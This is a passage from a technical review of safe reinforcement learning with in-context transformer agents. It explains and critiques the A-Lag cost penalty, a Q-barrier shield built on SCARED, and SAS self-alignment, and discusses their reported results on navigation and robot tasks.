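Return rose everywhere, but cost fell only on the grid and in HalfCheetah. The number of cells is also a poor guide to the benefit. Point and Car gained the most return although they reached 40 cells in both cases, the maximum there because the reward still to come is either 0 or 1. (Their steps did spread more evenly over those cells.)

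The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety either. The test budgets cover the whole range, and the students trained on varied budgets had already seen that range, while the others had been trained only at the top of it. A fairer test of variety would compare two sets of histories with the same average budget.

### A-Lag: a penalty that reacts to overspending

Even a student trained on varied budgets can respond to an overspent episode only in ways it has learned from the histories. A-Lag (action-level Lagrangian) adds an explicit response without changing the weights. It uses one extra output of the transformer, which predicts the immediate cost of each action, and reweights the student's choices:

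new probability ∝ old probability × exp(−λ × predicted cost).

The multiplier λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the student picks a costly action with probability 0.70 and a free one with probability 0.30, and the predicted costs are 1 and 0. (The unit is the standard deviation of the immediate cost in the training data.)

| λ | Probability of the costly action | Probability of the free action |
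|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.76 |

After each episode, A-Lag updates the multiplier by

next λ = λ + η × (episode cost − budget) / largest budget,

and keeps the result between 0 and a cap. On the grid, the step size η and the cap are both 1. If the budget is 5 and the first episode costs 11, λ rises from 0 to 0.4, and the costly action's probability falls from 0.70 to 0.61. If the next episode costs only 2, λ falls back to 0.2. SCARED also raises a multiplier when an episode exceeds its budget, but only during training, whereas A-Lag does so during deployment, using costs from the new task.

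Kwon and colleagues prove that, for a fixed history, raising the multiplier λ never raises the expected predicted cost. This cost falls at a rate equal to the variance of the predicted cost across the actions the policy might take, so raising λ changes nothing if all actions have the same predicted cost. The result provides little information about the actual cost of an episode, because different actions lead to different situations. The prediction also covers only the next step. If a robot accelerates now, the penalty would not reflect that it may exceed the speed limit a few steps later.

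The cap on λ is based on reward rather than safety. It is the largest value tested at which the final return on training tasks stayed above 75 per cent of its level without a penalty. However far a deployment overspends, λ can't exceed this cap, so on the grid the costly action in the example keeps a probability of at least 0.46.

### Expected cost and uncertain cost

A-Lag makes the student avoid actions with a high predicted cost, but it adds no penalty for uncertainty in the prediction. In the A/B record, both actions have an observed mean cost of 0.10. If the predictor matched these averages, A-Lag would multiply both probabilities by exp(−0.10λ), and the factor would cancel out. B would be as likely as before at every value of λ, even though its average comes from 4 trials and A's from 100.

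If the formula used upper bounds instead, the costs would be 0.24 for A and 0.78 for B. At λ = 2, the odds in favour of B would fall by about two thirds. More trials of B at the same average cost would remove most of that penalty, but A-Lag has no term that behaves this way.

An accurate predictor could still give unknown ground a moderate cost, since some of it is dangerous, but it would give the same cost to an action known to carry that much risk. The predictor also learns only from actions the teacher took. The teacher mostly avoids hazards it has already met, so the histories contain few of the repeated collisions that the predictor most needs to recognise.

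The multiplier also differs from pessimism in its timing. It starts at zero in every deployment, so in the first episode A-Lag acts exactly like the student without a correction. A-Lag becomes cautious only after an episode has gone over budget, whereas a pessimistic learner is most cautious at the start, when it has the least information about costs. On the training tasks, the average multiplier peaked within the first three episodes in Point, Car and the speed tasks, and around the tenth on the grid, then declined slowly. This delay is acceptable if an overrun only scratches a robot, but the correction would come too late if the first overrun could destroy it.

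### What A-Lag changed

Kwon and colleagues ran both methods on about 30 test tasks per environment, with 15 deployments per task and three trained models per method. The table gives Safe AD's result first, then A-Lag's. Excess cost is how far an episode goes over its budget, averaged over all episodes, with those within budget counted as zero.

| | Final return | Mean episode cost | Episodes over budget | Excess cost |
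|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.894 → 0.832 | 3.85 → 3.45 | 22.9% → 18.0% | 0.60 → 0.39 |
| Point | 0.173 → 0.164 | 10.04 → 9.69 | 13.9% → 13.7% | 4.20 → 3.88 |
| Car | 0.489 → 0.461 | 14.77 → 11.80 | 20.7% → 16.4% | 5.84 → 3.99 |
| HalfCheetah | 206.7 → 218.5 | 3.70 → 3.59 | 12.3% → 15.8% | 2.46 → 1.99 |
| Ant | 350.9 → 286.4 | 5.55 → 4.08 | 35.6% → 18.4% | 2.17 → 2.23 |

Mean cost fell in all five environments, and final return fell in four. The cost differences in Point and HalfCheetah are small enough that the choice of test tasks could explain them. A-Lag did not both violate the budget less often and earn a higher final return in any environment.

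In Ant, Safe AD and A-Lag had about the same excess cost, which is the violation rate multiplied by the average size of an overrun. A-Lag went over budget only half as often, but its overruns averaged about 12 units, compared with about 6 for Safe AD. In HalfCheetah, A-Lag went over budget more often than Safe AD, but by about 13 units on average instead of 20.

Excess cost is the better measure when each unit of cost does the same damage, such as wear on a joint, while the violation rate is better when the damage occurs as soon as the budget is crossed. Mean cost can hide both. In HalfCheetah, mean cost fell while violations became more common. A model can also have a low violation rate because it fails at the task. A constrained decision transformer (CDT), another model that takes reward and cost targets as inputs, went over budget in only 10.8 per cent of grid episodes, but it almost never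 found the goal.

The table's comparison of Safe AD with A-Lag also overstates the multiplier's effect, because the two are separately trained models. Kwon and colleagues therefore ran the A-Lag models again with λ held at zero. In Ant, their mean cost was 3.54, well below Safe AD's 5.55. Both methods train the policy with the same loss, so that difference probably comes from chance variation between training runs. Switching the multiplier on raised the mean cost to 4.08. It lowered the violation rate from 21.0 to 18.4 per cent but raised the excess cost from 1.56 to 2.23. The multiplier lowered mean cost in the other four environments, and it lowered the violation rate in all five, though only barely in Point.

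A-Lag's advantage over Safe AD also depends on the training data. A further experiment used half as many histories and varied the share that came from the stronger expert. A-Lag had a lower mean cost than Safe AD in 16 of 25 cases. In Ant, when all the histories came from the weaker expert, A-Lag's cost was 18.95, three times Safe AD's.

A fixed multiplier, chosen on the training tasks and active from the first episode, did nearly as well in some environments. On the grid, its violation rate was 19.0 per cent, against 18.0 for the adaptive multiplier, with the same return. In Ant, it had fewer violations and a lower cost than the adaptive one. The adaptive multiplier did better in Car and HalfCheetah, where it reduced violations by about 2 percentage points but lowered the return somewhat. In Point and Car, raising the fixed multiplier sometimes increased the violation rate on the training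 tasks, even though it lowers the predicted cost of each choice.

### A shield that uses disagreement as a warning

The latent Q-barrier shield, which Kwon and colleagues built on top of SCARED, differs from A-Lag in two ways. It predicts cost over the rest of the episode instead of at the next step, and it penalises uncertainty to some extent because it uses the highest of four predictions.

Suppose the remaining budget is 1. For one action, all four networks predict a cost of 1, and for another they predict 0, 0.5, 1 and 2.5. Both averages are 1, so a penalty on average predicted cost would be the same for both actions. The shield counts the second action's cost as 2.5, which is 1.5 over the budget, and multiplies its weight by exp(−1.5), or about 0.22.

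This resembles an upper confidence bound, but it has no known error rate. If all four networks underestimate the cost of a dangerous action, the maximum is also too low and the action looks safe. Taking the maximum also did not consistently make the predictions more cautious. A step passes one check of caution if the predicted cost of an action is at least the cost it incurs plus the lowest predicted cost of continuing. Taking the maximum instead of the average raised the share of steps that passed from 66.7 to 72.2 per cent on the grid, from 78.6 to 89.8 in Car and from 88.6 to 89.9 in Ant, but lowered it from 93.2 to 89.8 in Point and from 72.8 to 70.5 in HalfCheetah. The maximum raises the predictions for the next step as well as the current one, so it can make the check harder to pass.

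The shield in the experiments is also more lenient than its definition. Before comparing the predicted cost with the remaining budget, it multiplies the budget by 1.25 on the grid and in the speed tasks, and by 1.5 in Point and Car. With 10 units left in Point, a predicted cost of 14 would bring no penalty. Taking the highest prediction therefore has an effect only when that prediction exceeds the enlarged budget.

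The penalty is also relative. In the tasks with continuous movement, the shield samples eight actions from SCARED's policy and reweights them. If all eight exceed the budget by the same amount, the penalties cancel out and the shield changes nothing. A stricter version removes every action over the budget and, if none remain, uses the one with the lowest predicted cost. It performed about the same as the softer version in most environments but had a higher cost in HalfCheetah, perhaps because small prediction errors pushed actions across the threshold.

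Kwon and colleagues prove a bound on how far an episode can exceed its budget. At each step, the bound grows by the error of the learned predictions and by the difference between the chosen action's predicted cost and the lowest predicted cost available. If these add up to 0.1 per step, and the shield starts with an action predicted to stay within the budget, an episode of 75 steps could exceed the budget by 7.5. The theorem is informative only when the predictions are very accurate, and it gives no guarantee for the complete system.

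In Ant, the shield raised SCARED's return by 31 per cent and cut its cost by 74 per cent. In Point and Car, it cut cost by 25 and 20 per cent, but these figures leave out the first episodes, in which the shielded agent had a higher cost than SCARED. In a separate test that covered a range of budgets and counted all episodes, the reductions were only 2 and 1 per cent. So in these two tasks, the shield did not provide the extra early protection that pessimism about unknown costs should bring. The shielded agent's average cost also exceeded budgets close to zero, where even small prediction errors matter.

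There is no direct comparison between the shield and A-Lag. Kwon and colleagues left SCARED and its shield out of the distillation experiments because both learn by practice in the training environments, while A-Lag learns from fixed histories.

### Avoiding the unfamiliar

*Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (Han, Kim and Lee, 2026) corrects a trained transformer with a different method, SAS (Self-Alignment for Safety), which keeps the agent close to situations that were common in its training data. The title refers to Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a system stays within a safe region. Such a function gives each state a value that never rises as the system moves, so a system that starts below a certain value stays below it.

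SAS gives each combination of state and action the value

E = −log(estimated frequency of the combination),

which is high for rare combinations. Before acting, it does the following:

1. The transformer imagines several possible runs from the starting state, using a learned model of the environment.
2. SAS finds the rarest combination in each run and keeps the run in which this value is least extreme.
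3. It places a short segment of that run at the start of the transformer's input, as if it had already happened.
4. The transformer imagines further runs from this input. SAS picks the one that best meets a condition based on Lyapunov functions, and a segment of that run becomes the final prompt.

If the rarest combinations in three imagined runs have frequencies of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.05, their values are 4.6, 6.9 and 3.0, so SAS keeps the third run. The weights stay fixed throughout.

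SAS penalises a kind of uncertainty, because the training data give the least evidence about rare combinations. But its penalty doesn't depend on cost. If we applied the same formula to the A/B record, A would have a value of 0.04 and B a value of 3.26, so SAS would favour A, even if all 100 trials of A had been harmful. SAS selects a prompt by familiarity alone. LCB also favours the familiar action, but it weighs familiarity against the observed reward, and a cost test weighs it against the observed cost.

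Han and colleagues argue that staying in the common part of the data keeps cost within its limit. Their condition uses the highest possible cost per step but not the cost of the particular action, so a dangerous action that is common in the data would meet it. The formula also becomes stricter as the cost limit rises, when it should become looser. They explain the method's success more convincingly by noting that the safety datasets come largely from agents that had learned to avoid hazards, so common situations in them are mostly safe. A model trained on expert-biased records can look pessimistic for the same reason.

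On 12 simulated navigation and pushing tasks, SAS lowered the average cost of CDT from 1.18 to 0.895, on a scale where 1 is the cost limit, and left its reward almost unchanged. The number of tasks over the cost limit fell from nine to three. Cost rose in three tasks, two of which stayed below the limit. SAS also lowered the average cost of a transformer trained without cost information, but only to 1.03, still slightly above the limit.

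In tests with walking robots, the benefit of SAS depended on the quality of the data. An episode counted as a failure if it ended early because the robot had reached an unhealthy state. For a humanoid robot, SAS reduced failures from 20 to 10 per cent with expert data, but only from 97 to 87 per cent with medium-quality data. A one-legged hopping robot trained on medium-quality data failed in every episode with or without SAS.

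SAS also doesn't learn about a new hazard the way SCARED or A-Lag can. Its imagined runs come from a model of past data, and the starting state is the only new information they use. If someone placed an obstacle on a path that was always clear in the training data, SAS would still treat that path as familiar when choosing its prompt.
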